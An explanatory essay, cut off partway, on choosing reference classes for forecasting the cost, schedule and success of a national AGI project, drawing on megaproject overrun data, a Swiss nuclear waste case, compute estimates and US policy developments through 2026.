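# Choosing the reference class for forecasting a national AGI project

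## How the record of past projects is used to forecast a new one

Reference class forecasting uses the results of similar projects that have ended to predict what a new project will cost, how long it will take or whether it will succeed. Those past projects form the reference class. Transport planners use the method for roads and railways, where they can draw on hundreds of finished schemes.

A national AGI project would be a programme that a government starts, funds or directs with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI mostly refers to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, though definitions vary. Nobody has finished such a project, so a forecaster has to use the record of other kinds of project, such as wartime weapons programmes, space programmes, power stations, IT systems, earlier AI models or big science. These records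 differ so widely that the choice between them can affect the forecast more than anything in the project's own plan. It is easier to see how this method works, and how it goes wrong, by looking first at projects with better data.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the theory with Amos Tversky in the 1970s, liked to explain it with a failure of his own. He was working with a group of teachers and academics on a new subject for Israeli high schools. He asked everyone to write down, separately, when they would hand a finished textbook to the Ministry of Education, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member of the team who knew curriculum development well how other teams had fared from the same stage. According to the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the expert replied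 that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that he could recall none of the rest finishing in less than seven years or taking more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the result.

Oddly, the expert had written down an optimistic forecast like everyone else. He had two forecasts for the same project and had not connected them. The first came from the inside view, which starts from the project's own plan, its resources and the obstacles its planners can foresee. The second came from the outside view, which ignores these details and compares the project with others of its kind.

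His answer also contained two base rates (a base rate is how often, or by how much on average, something happened in the class): four teams in ten never finished, and those that did took seven to ten years. Most of the data on large projects concern those that finished, so a forecaster who has only those data doesn't yet know how often such projects are never completed.

The story is weak evidence because the whole reference class came from one man's memory and nobody checked it. Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment with new college students, who on average expected to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group had to state their own entrance scores and their peers' scores before rating themselves, and their average rating was 20% lower. These students were still overconfident, but the experimenters had only made them consider scores they already knew.

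Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why planned costs are too low. One is optimism bias, which is an honest error, and the other is strategic misrepresentation, in which sponsors deliberately understate the cost to win approval. The outside view corrects the estimate for both because it doesn't depend on what sponsors believe or claim. He thinks the corrected estimate is likely to be used when forecasters want to be accurate, but not when they gain from being wrong, unless an independent body makes the forecast and someone is penalized for a bad one.

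### From a distribution to a budget

Flyvbjerg breaks the method into three steps. First, find a class of past projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable. Second, collect their results and work out the distribution. Third, place the new project in that distribution. For cost, the quantity in question is usually the overrun:

cost overrun = (actual cost ÷ baseline cost) − 1

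The baseline is a specific, dated estimate. If a project had a baseline of £100 million and cost £150 million, it overran by 50%. Schedule overrun is calculated the same way, using durations instead of costs.

An uplift is the percentage that a forecaster adds to the new project's estimate to reach a chosen chance of staying within it. She reads it straight off the distribution. Flyvbjerg's class for roads had 172 finished projects, and half of them overran by no more than about 15%. Add 15% to the estimate for a new motorway and the result is its P50, a figure with a 50% chance of holding. Four-fifths of the roads overran by no more than 32%, so an uplift of 32% gives the P80. A £100 million motorway therefore needs £115 million at P50 and £132 million at P80. For rail the uplifts are 40% and 57%, which turn a £300 million metro into one of £420 million or £471 million. (Flyvbjerg's paper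 prints £504 million for the second figure, but that matches his 68% uplift for a 90% chance.)

P50 suits a funder with many projects, whose savings on one can cover losses on another. For a stand-alone project with no reserve funding, Flyvbjerg recommends the 80th to 90th percentile. A national AGI project would be one very large bet, which points to the upper end, and the choice of class makes a bigger difference at high percentiles. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) calculates an uplift for the Olympic Games of 118% at P50 and 273% at P80. Raising the chance of staying within budget from 50% to 80% therefore adds 155 percentage points to the uplift for an Olympics, compared with 17 for a road.

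The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first practical use of the British uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed the business case for Edinburgh Tram Line 2. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts measure overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, and the tram had not yet reached an outline business case.

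Edinburgh's trams opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or roughly £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is loose because the route that opened differed slightly from the one Arup had reviewed. A single overrun also doesn't refute a P80 estimate, which one project in five should exceed, but a P80 doesn't indicate how large those overruns will be.

### One project, many classes

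The hardest part is in the first of the three steps. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, was to live to sixty-one. The survival rate for Englishmen of fifty differs from the rate for consumptives, and Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others. Hans Reichenbach later called the difficulty of deciding which group to use the problem of the reference class.

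An obvious answer is to use only cases that share every feature which affects the outcome. The philosopher James Franklin has defended a version of that. But each extra feature shrinks the class, and a forecaster who insists on all of them soon has nobody left to count. (Uniqueness bias, the tendency of planners to see their project as more singular than it is, leads to the same empty class by a shorter route.)

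Budzier and Flyvbjerg give base rates for 25 project types, taken from the Oxford Projects Database as of the second quarter of 2023. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner had published a nearly identical table in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) has a newer version, covering 23 types and 11,011 projects. The table here shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of reference class. It lists sixteen types from the 2023 data, with the 2026 averages beside them.

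| Project type | Projects (2023 data) | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over | Mean overrun in the 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% | 233% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% | 120% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% | 73% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% | 75% (hydroelectric), 71% (other) |
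| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% | 60% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% | 58% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% | 52% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 29 | 48% | 21% | 38% | 34% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% | 39% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 51% | 16% | 27% |
| Thermal power | 189 | 18% | 44% | 13% | 18% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% | 15% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% | 12% |
| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% | 8% |
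| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% | 1% |

A planner who estimates a project at $10 billion would expect a final bill of $10.1 billion after comparing it with solar farms, but $33.8 billion after comparing it with nuclear waste stores. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports that a separate study of energy projects also put nuclear and solar at opposite ends of the ranking, so the order is not specific to one database.

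The figures exclude inflation and measure overruns from the estimate at the final investment decision, when the funder commits to build. Both choices make the figures lower. The average overrun across the Olympic Games is 159% in real terms but 302% with inflation included. The earliest estimates are usually the lowest, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect significantly higher overruns against a draft business case or a feasibility study. The uplifts should therefore be added only to estimates made in real terms at the final investment decision. Adding them to the first figure a minister announces repeats the error that Arup pointed out in Edinburgh.

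The sample is also skewed by selection, because the compilers accept only projects with reliable written records, and organisations that keep and share such records probably manage projects better than most. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the wider population may do worse than their sample. Cancelled projects are also missing, because they never have a final cost to compare with the baseline. A table like this one would leave out the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a project will be abandoned.

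The mean overrun for a class can be far above the median. IT projects overran by 73% on average, yet 59% of them came in on or under budget, so the P50 uplift for an IT project is zero. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a hydroelectric scheme in Canada, gives hydro dams a mean overrun of 96% and a median of 32%. Gaps like these are typical of a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme overruns are far more common than in a bell curve. A forecaster who quotes a single base rate for a class has therefore already chosen between the mean and the median.

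The classes also change over time. Between the 2023 and 2026 tables, the average for nuclear decommissioning fell from 48% to 34%, while the number of projects in the class fell from 29 to 16. Rail lost 168 projects, and its average rose from 34% to 39%. Since the costs of finished projects are fixed, the averages changed because the compilers changed which projects they counted. In a class of a few dozen projects, that is enough to shift the forecast noticeably.

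Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the large differences between types to modularity. They use the term "modular natives" for projects that consist of one standard unit repeated many times, and they put solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines in this group. These four types average an overrun of 12%, against 54% for everything else. The explanation is plausible, and they give an engineering reason for each of the four. But they admit that modularity has no accepted measure, and the four types they classed as modular are exactly the four with the lowest overruns in their ranking. Groups drawn up with the results in view are likely to show a difference whether or not the theory behind them is right. The remaining types hardly form a natural class either, since 5,360 of their 10,399 projects are IT, which *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* found to be the only type with a tail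 so heavy that its theoretical average is infinite.

### The Swiss nuclear waste stores

A Swiss case shows a forecaster using numerical data to choose between candidate reference classes. Switzerland plans to bury its radioactive waste deep underground, and an official 2016 study estimated the cost. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies reference class forecasting to that estimate.

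Three kinds of past project looked relevant to forecasting a nuclear waste store. Other nuclear waste stores are the closest match in purpose, but very few have been built. Projects to build nuclear power stations are plentiful and face similar safety regulation and public opposition. Underground mines also require digging shafts and tunnels in rock.

The choice of reference class was based on Wilcoxon tests. A Wilcoxon test ranks the projects from two groups together, from the smallest overrun to the largest, and adds up the ranks in one group. If the sum is far from the average for random shuffles of the projects, the groups probably differ. The p-value is the share of shuffles that would give a sum at least as far from that average, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally called significant. Because the test uses only the order of the overruns, one extremely large overrun cannot swing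 the result. Testing classes this way is common practice, and the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* has a section on it.

The analysts first compared cost overruns at stores for high-level waste with those at stores for low- and intermediate-level waste and found no significant difference. They then compared the stores with new nuclear power stations and again found similar overruns. Mining projects had a significantly different profile of cost overrun, so the analysts left them out and pooled the stores with the power stations, which gave them 216 nuclear projects. They interpreted this to mean that the causes of overruns at waste stores have more in common with those at other nuclear projects than with those in mining.

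Overruns in the historic data ranged from −30% to 1,900%, and the middle 90% of projects fell between 2% and 427%. An estimate needs an uplift of 67% to have a 50% chance of not being exceeded (P50), and 202% to have an 80% chance (P80). The official bodies had recommended contingencies of between 23% and 46%, which are below the P50 uplift.

The study estimates a cost of about CHF 14 billion at P50 and CHF 25 billion at P80. Its tables contain two slightly different base estimates, but the choice between them makes little difference. The base of CHF 8.13 billion gives 13.6 billion at P50 and 24.6 billion at P80, while the base of CHF 8.23 billion gives 13.7 billion and 24.9 billion. Applying the official contingencies to the same bases would give between 10 and 12 billion.

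If the analysts had gone by the physical work and used deep mines, which had a median overrun of 0%, the P50 uplift would have been zero and the P50 would have stayed at a little over CHF 8 billion. The Oxford table shows a similar result for mining in general, where 51% of projects came in on or under budget. Treating a repository as more like a reactor than a mine therefore adds CHF 5.5 billion to the median forecast.

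### How much weight the tests can bear

The Swiss procedure pools groups of projects when the difference between them is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because a high p-value can also mean that there are too few projects to tell, and the Swiss data had as few as 11 projects in a group.

By a rough calculation, 11 projects are too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference in average overrun. The calculation uses the standard formula for comparing two averages, with 11 projects in one group and 196 in the other (the number of nuclear power plants in the Oxford table). It assumes that overruns have a standard deviation of 62 percentage points, the figure Flyvbjerg found for bridges and tunnels. The true averages would then have to differ by about 54 points for a test at the usual 5% level to detect the difference four times out of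 five. On the Swiss base, 54 points is CHF 4.4 billion. The 54 is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because a rank test handles outliers better than this formula does. Nuclear overruns probably vary more than those of bridges and tunnels, though, which would make a difference even harder to detect.

*Different Cost Performance* (2013) reports that the average cost overrun on Dutch bridges and tunnels was twice as large as on roads and railways, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). Under the Swiss rule, a forecaster could have pooled all these projects without mentioning the twofold difference.

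When the analysts tested shallower mines against the waste stores, the p-values were 0.340 and 0.131, neither of them significant. If a non-significant difference was enough to let power stations into the class, it should have been enough for shallower mines too. This suggests that the analysts relied more on their judgement about nuclear projects than on the tests. That judgement may well be sound, and I would not read the p-values as proof that mines belong in the class.

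Because the test uses ranks, it mostly detects whether one group's overruns are generally higher than the other's, whereas a P80 depends only on the upper part of the distribution. In the Oxford table, similar shares of nuclear stores (48%) and nuclear power plants (55%) overran by more than half. Yet the average overrun is 238% for the stores and 120% for the plants, so the worst stores, or perhaps only one, must have overrun by much more. A single project at 1,900%, the largest overrun in the Swiss data, would add 83 percentage points to the average of a class of 23. There are too few cases to tell whether stores have a heavier tail than plants. Since even the 2026 table has only 25 storage projects, plants must make up the great majority of the Swiss pool, which makes the 202% close to a P80 for building reactors.

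An equivalence test is a better way to decide whether to pool groups of past projects. It assumes the groups differ until the data show they are similar. The analyst decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 20 percentage points of overrun, and pools the groups only if the data rule out anything larger. Data from 11 projects would almost never do so, and the analyst would then have to report that the record can't settle whether the groups are similar enough to pool.

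In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would tell a forecaster to choose more than one class and look at the statistics of all of them. If the classes agree, the answer is probably about right. If they don't, "you need to do some more thinking." For the Swiss repositories, the classes' medians differ by a factor of about 1.7, so a forecaster would have to think about causes. Knowing how much of a repository's budget goes into excavation, and how much into licensing, safety cases and waiting for permission, would help more in deciding whether mines belong in the class than another round of tests on the same few repositories.

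The samples are even smaller for a national AGI project. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether three wartime weapons programmes overran differently from three space programmes. Six projects can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the lowest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give is 2 in 20, or 0.10. Even if every weapons programme had overrun tenfold and every space programme had finished on budget, the difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The forecaster therefore has to choose between the classes by comparing what the projects consisted of and how governments ran them, which requires first knowing what the AGI project itself consists of.

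## Defining the AGI project before choosing its comparisons

A government could pursue AGI by building it in its own laboratory, forcing private laboratories to merge, paying for computing capacity, or coordinating the firms already working on it. The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" could describe any of these, but they would spend money on different things and run into different problems. A forecaster therefore has to know which form the project would take before choosing its comparisons.

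### Forms of project and their precedents

In a state laboratory, the government would hire the researchers, own the computers and train the model itself. The closest precedents are the wartime weapons laboratories and, for a slower and more open version, big science. The atomic bomb is a poor match in one respect, because no company was ahead of the government in building one. A state AGI laboratory would have to catch up with industry first. Four of the eleven participants in the forecasting workshop behind *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* objected that government laboratories were far behind in computing and especially in talent.

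A forced merger would avoid that problem, since the government would take over working models along with the staff and chips behind them. Wartime mobilisation is the nearest precedent for this compulsion. The Manhattan Project could make suppliers put its orders first, and Title I of the Defense Production Act gives today's president a similar power. There is much less precedent for outright nationalisation. The workshop's organisers collected 35 past American innovations, and none involved the government taking over a private laboratory partway through the work. Much of the daily effort would go into getting rival teams to share software and computers, so the record of large IT projects is relevant too. One participant also warned that staff might resign in protest, a risk that bridge builders don't usually have to consider.

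If the government only paid for computing, it would be running a construction programme. It would order chips, buildings and power stations, and a forecaster could use the records of past data centre and power station projects. Such a programme could finish on time and on budget without anyone having built AGI.

At its closest, coordination means that the government divides the work among several laboratories and directs all of it. The workshop's organisers give ARPANET, the state-funded computer network that preceded the internet, as a model. At its loosest, the government only sets rules for firms that spend their own money, in which case there is no public estimate to overrun and past projects offer little guidance on cost. A contract with a single company falls between coordination and a state laboratory. The organisers compare it to Lockheed Martin's work on fighter jets, which makes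 defence procurement the natural reference class.

A real project would probably mix these forms, and the mix affects which reference class suits which forecast. If 80% of the budget bought computing hardware and researchers were paid from the rest, the cost forecast would be based mostly on the record of construction projects, but the chance of ending without AGI would depend mainly on the research.

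### How large a project could be

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to acquiring AGI. This was the Commission's top recommendation, and it is the clearest American proposal for a national AGI project because it has both state funding and AGI as the stated aim. But the comparison doesn't specify how the project would be organised, since the original Manhattan Project combined laboratories, factories and private contractors.

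Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what such a programme might buy. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and they defined the project by three features:

1. The US government initiates it.
2. It consolidates private AI resources, such as computing.
3. Its total investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

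They left open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms. They also assumed plenty of money and political support so they could focus on the physical limits.

The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which is about $122 billion a year today. Apollo-era NASA reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion. To turn the larger budget into computing, Berg and Ho started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the number of them used in training is the usual measure of a training run's size.) They assumed three years of spending, chips that improve by 30% a year for the same money, and a final run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

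0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The 0.4 is the share of the chips' capacity that training would use, and the 2 accounts for a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

A second estimate, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline estimate, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two. Such a run would use about 500 times as much compute as the largest run at the time of writing and roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run.

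Berg and Ho estimate the power requirement at 7.4 GW, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. This estimate depends heavily on more efficient chips. By their figures for server power and overhead, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 38 GW. They reach 7.4 GW by assuming 40% utilisation and hardware that becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year.

An earlier Epoch report had found that power plants above 3 GW take around five years to build. Berg and Ho expected government backing to change this, and pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027. They may be right, but this is an inside-view argument that sets aside the five-year base rate. They also acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers usually need time for smaller trial runs before they attempt a very large one.

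The budget is the most clearly outdated part of the analysis. Tom's Hardware, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about three times the Apollo figure and six times the Manhattan one. The comparison is generous to the companies, because their total includes warehouses, foreign sites and computing for ordinary customers, and is split among four rivals. Still, a third of the total would roughly match Apollo's peak share of GDP, so spending on that scale no longer distinguishes a national project from ordinary business.

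A government could still contribute by pooling the country's chips. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. The gain depends on how evenly the chips are divided among firms, not on total spending, so the growth in spending doesn't undermine the estimate.

The date now looks too early, because the calculation is based on three years of chip purchases starting in mid-2025, and no American project of this kind had begun by December 2026. A project that started in 2027 and bought its own chips at the same rate would place its third year's orders in 2029. It could go faster only by taking over chips that companies already had.

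Even with a later date, the result would be a poor baseline for AGI because it is an estimate of computing under favourable conditions, and nobody knows whether 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough.

### American programmes at the end of 2026

The American programmes that come closest to the Commission's proposal don't aim to build AGI. The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, with about 15 agencies taking part. The department chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). A further round in October brought the first year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The second-phase awards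 in that round came to $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but its funding is on a much smaller scale. Agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Together, these commitments equal about 3% of what the US would spend in a single year at Apollo's share of GDP. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Genesis is a portfolio of research awards that relies partly on companies for its models, so it resembles big science much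 more than a crash programme.

The official vocabulary makes such programmes easy to misclassify. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The order also requires officials to propose a federal definition of the new term. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race for Super Intelligence and lists Genesis, data centre permits and a schools competition under that heading. A forecaster who classified programmes by name would count all three as AGI projects.

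Two US task forces launched in late 2026 coordinate work on AI, and neither has a technical goal that it could miss. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members coordinate federal AI policy and have 120 days to report to the president on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. The Justice Department followed in November with a task force to protect American AI from criminals and foreign states. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at its launch that American innovators would continue to power the technology's development, as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the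 Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Some politicians and writers want the state to own part of the industry. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a related plan under which OpenAI would donate shares. A government that received donated shares would not be starting, funding or directing a programme, so this would not be a national AGI project. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for full nationalisation, which could become such a project if the government kept AGI as the goal. Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

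The newest proposals would slow AGI development. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that Congress require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Congress had passed no new law since Amodei's first appeal in September. A pause of that length for each of five model generations would add 300 to 450 days to a project's schedule. Historical overruns would not include this delay, so a forecaster would have to add it separately.

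### Why a baseline is hard to fix

A road has a fixed route, so when the work goes badly the builders spend more or finish later. An AGI programme could easily have a fixed budget and a flexible goal instead. Suppose Congress gives a programme $100 billion a year for five years, and at the end its best system passes 70% of an agreed set of tasks. The programme has spent the planned $500 billion, so its cost overrun is (500 ÷ 500) − 1, which is zero. Its schedule overrun is also zero, even though it has not produced AGI.

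An AGI project's managers could also lower the target. If they replaced "virtually any cognitive task" with "most office work", the same system might count as a success. Genesis shows how loose a large programme's goals can be. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity and impact of American research spending within a decade, but that he and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single outcome. This is reasonable for a programme with 297 projects in many fields, but it would leave nobody able to decide whether an AGI project had delivered what the government paid for.

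The project's cost can be just as vague. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has denied reports that his office diverts research funds to Genesis. Whoever is right, a programme's cost depends on how its accountants count money, staff and computers borrowed from elsewhere. A forced merger would make the cost much harder to calculate, because companies would have paid for most of the research before the government got involved.

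A usable baseline therefore needs a test of completion, a cost in real terms and a date, all fixed when the funder commits. The forecast should be of the cost of reaching the goal, which can differ from the amount spent. If the imaginary programme stops after $500 billion, the forecaster knows only that reaching AGI by that route would have cost more. Statisticians call this a censored observation and can use it as a lower bound instead of discarding it. The early estimates for the atomic bomb and Apollo, which came before anyone had settled designs, need the same care.

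Writing the test is possible but awkward. The workshop's organisers needed one for their forecasting question about AIR-10, their name for a system that would make leading researchers' progress on AI algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, an experimenter would randomly assign some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others to work for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had the system would then compare the results. The organisers accepted that this experiment might never happen, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide. AIR-10 is also narrower than AGI, since a system could transform AI research while being poor at many other jobs. A project could therefore achieve AIR-10 and report success to funders who thought they had paid for AGI.

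### What finished projects leave out

Failure here means that a government cancels the project or that the project ends without reaching its stated technical goal. Being late or over budget doesn't count. The Oxford table leaves out cancelled projects, so it can't provide a failure rate.

The omission also affects how a forecaster should read an uplift, because a P80 from finished projects holds only for a project that finishes. The chance that a new project both finishes and stays within its P80 is:

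chance of finishing × 0.8

If one project in ten is abandoned, the chance of finishing within the P80 estimate is 72%. If four in ten are abandoned, as with the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story, it falls to 48%. The database would give the same P80 in both cases because it contains only finished projects.

Leaving out the missing projects may also make overruns look too small. Governments are more likely to cancel a project when its costs are climbing, so the missing projects may be the ones that were heading for the largest overruns. This bias is hard to measure because governments also cancel projects for other reasons, such as elections, wars or changing priorities.

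To estimate the chance of failure, a forecaster needs a list of projects compiled from budgets or contracts when the projects began, and a record of how each one ended. Such lists are harder to assemble than tables of final costs, because few people write histories of programmes that ended early and with little publicity.

AGI adds some cases that are hard to classify, and a forecaster who decides how to count them after the event can produce almost any failure rate. If a private company reached AGI first and the government then closed its own project, the closure would count as a failure, even if officials were happy to buy the company's system. If the government bought a finished model without having run a project, there would be no project to score. If Congress imposed a pause and the project later reached its goal, the result would count as a delay.

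### Whether there will be a project at all

Forecasts of how a national AGI project would go assume that one exists. Whether a government will start one is a separate question, and past projects provide different evidence about it. Opinions have varied widely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In 2025, a forecast on the site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop transformative AI at 13%.

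*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a more structured attempt. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Eleven took part, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). In a three-hour online session, participants first made forecasts alone. They then saw one another's reasoning and the data on past innovations, discussed their disagreements, and gave final forecasts. Unlike some older methods, the protocol doesn't push the group towards a consensus.

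The question was how likely it is that a government-led project built AIR-10, if AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Regulation alone would not qualify, even if the president could halt a company's training run. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would therefore not meet this definition.

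The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also split the total by form:

| Form of project | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Contract with one private company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

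A forced merger of several laboratories would count as a consortium here, but a government that only built data centres would not appear in the table. Participants favoured the consortium partly because the government would not have to pick a winner. If there was a project, they gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Defence and civilian programmes have different records, so this affects the choice of reference class.

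The organisers sorted the 35 past innovations into five overlapping reference classes. The government had led 23% of the historical AI developments, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering technologies and 78% of the megaprojects. With equal weight on each class, the organisers' statistical model gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

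Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of these data, but most didn't move far. Their initial answers accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. They may have been right to be cautious, because a technology's label can depend on which stage of its history we choose to count as its development. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane privately, for example, but during the Second World War aircraft makers worked mainly for governments. With only 35 cases, a few such choices could shift a class by many percentage points.

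It would be a mistake to read the 34% as a project's chance of success. It is the share of successful futures in which the government leads, and the past innovations behind it are all things that somebody managed to build. The chance that a project succeeds once it has started is:

0.34 × (chance that AIR-10 first appears in the US by 2035) ÷ (chance that the government starts a project)

Suppose the chance of AIR-10 is 60%. If the government has a 30% chance of starting a project, a project that starts has a 68% chance of reaching AIR-10 first. If the government has a 90% chance of starting one, that falls to 23%. The workshop's result fits both cases equally well, so it can't replace a record of how large technical projects have ended.

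### Features for judging each class

No past project matches an AGI project in every respect. Six features most affect whether a past project's results apply to an AGI project. The first two matter mainly for estimating the chance of failure, and the other four also matter for estimating cost and schedule.

1. Whether the goal is known to be achievable. Road builders know that roads can exist. Nobody has yet shown that a given budget will produce AGI, so a class made up of familiar structures will understate the chance of failure. Some goals in AI are safer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended building an American alternative to China's open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, and the Chinese models already show that it is possible.

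2. Whether completion can be recognised. A power station either supplies electricity or it doesn't. With AGI, experts might argue for years over whether a system qualifies, and officials could stop early and declare success.

3. Whether the work has repeatable parts. Installing chips by the million gives builders many chances to learn, and modular projects have had smaller overruns. Research has fewer repeated steps. A project could therefore do well on its data centres and badly on its models.

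4. How urgent the work is. A government in a hurry can pay for several approaches at once and accept waste, which may shorten the schedule while raising the cost. The pauses that AI executives proposed in November 2026 would have the opposite effect on the schedule.

5. How free the project is from budget limits. Berg and Ho assumed ample funding, but Congress refused Genesis's lead department a small fraction of that amount. When the budget is tight, problems tend to appear as delay or missing capability. A class of projects with almost unlimited funds would give the wrong picture.

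6. Whether there are rivals. China is one, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on its effort to control the supply of AI from silicon wafers to trained models. American companies would be rivals too, unless the government absorbed them. A rival can keep money flowing to a project that would otherwise lose support, but it can also finish first and leave the government with little reason to continue.

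## Wartime weapons programmes as the comparison

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" have chosen a reference class, usually with only one project in it. The Manhattan Project produced atomic bombs less than three years after President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, at about five times the estimate its planners had given him. Before applying that record to AGI, a forecaster needs to know why the project was so fast and how other wartime programmes turned out.

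### The case for a wartime comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for this comparison in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems much smarter than humans to be decisive in war, and he finds it absurd that a government would leave them to a start-up. He also expects a national project to start slowly and then expand suddenly, as the atomic bomb programme did. The US government initially spent $6,000 on uranium research, and American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months before they launched a full effort in December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

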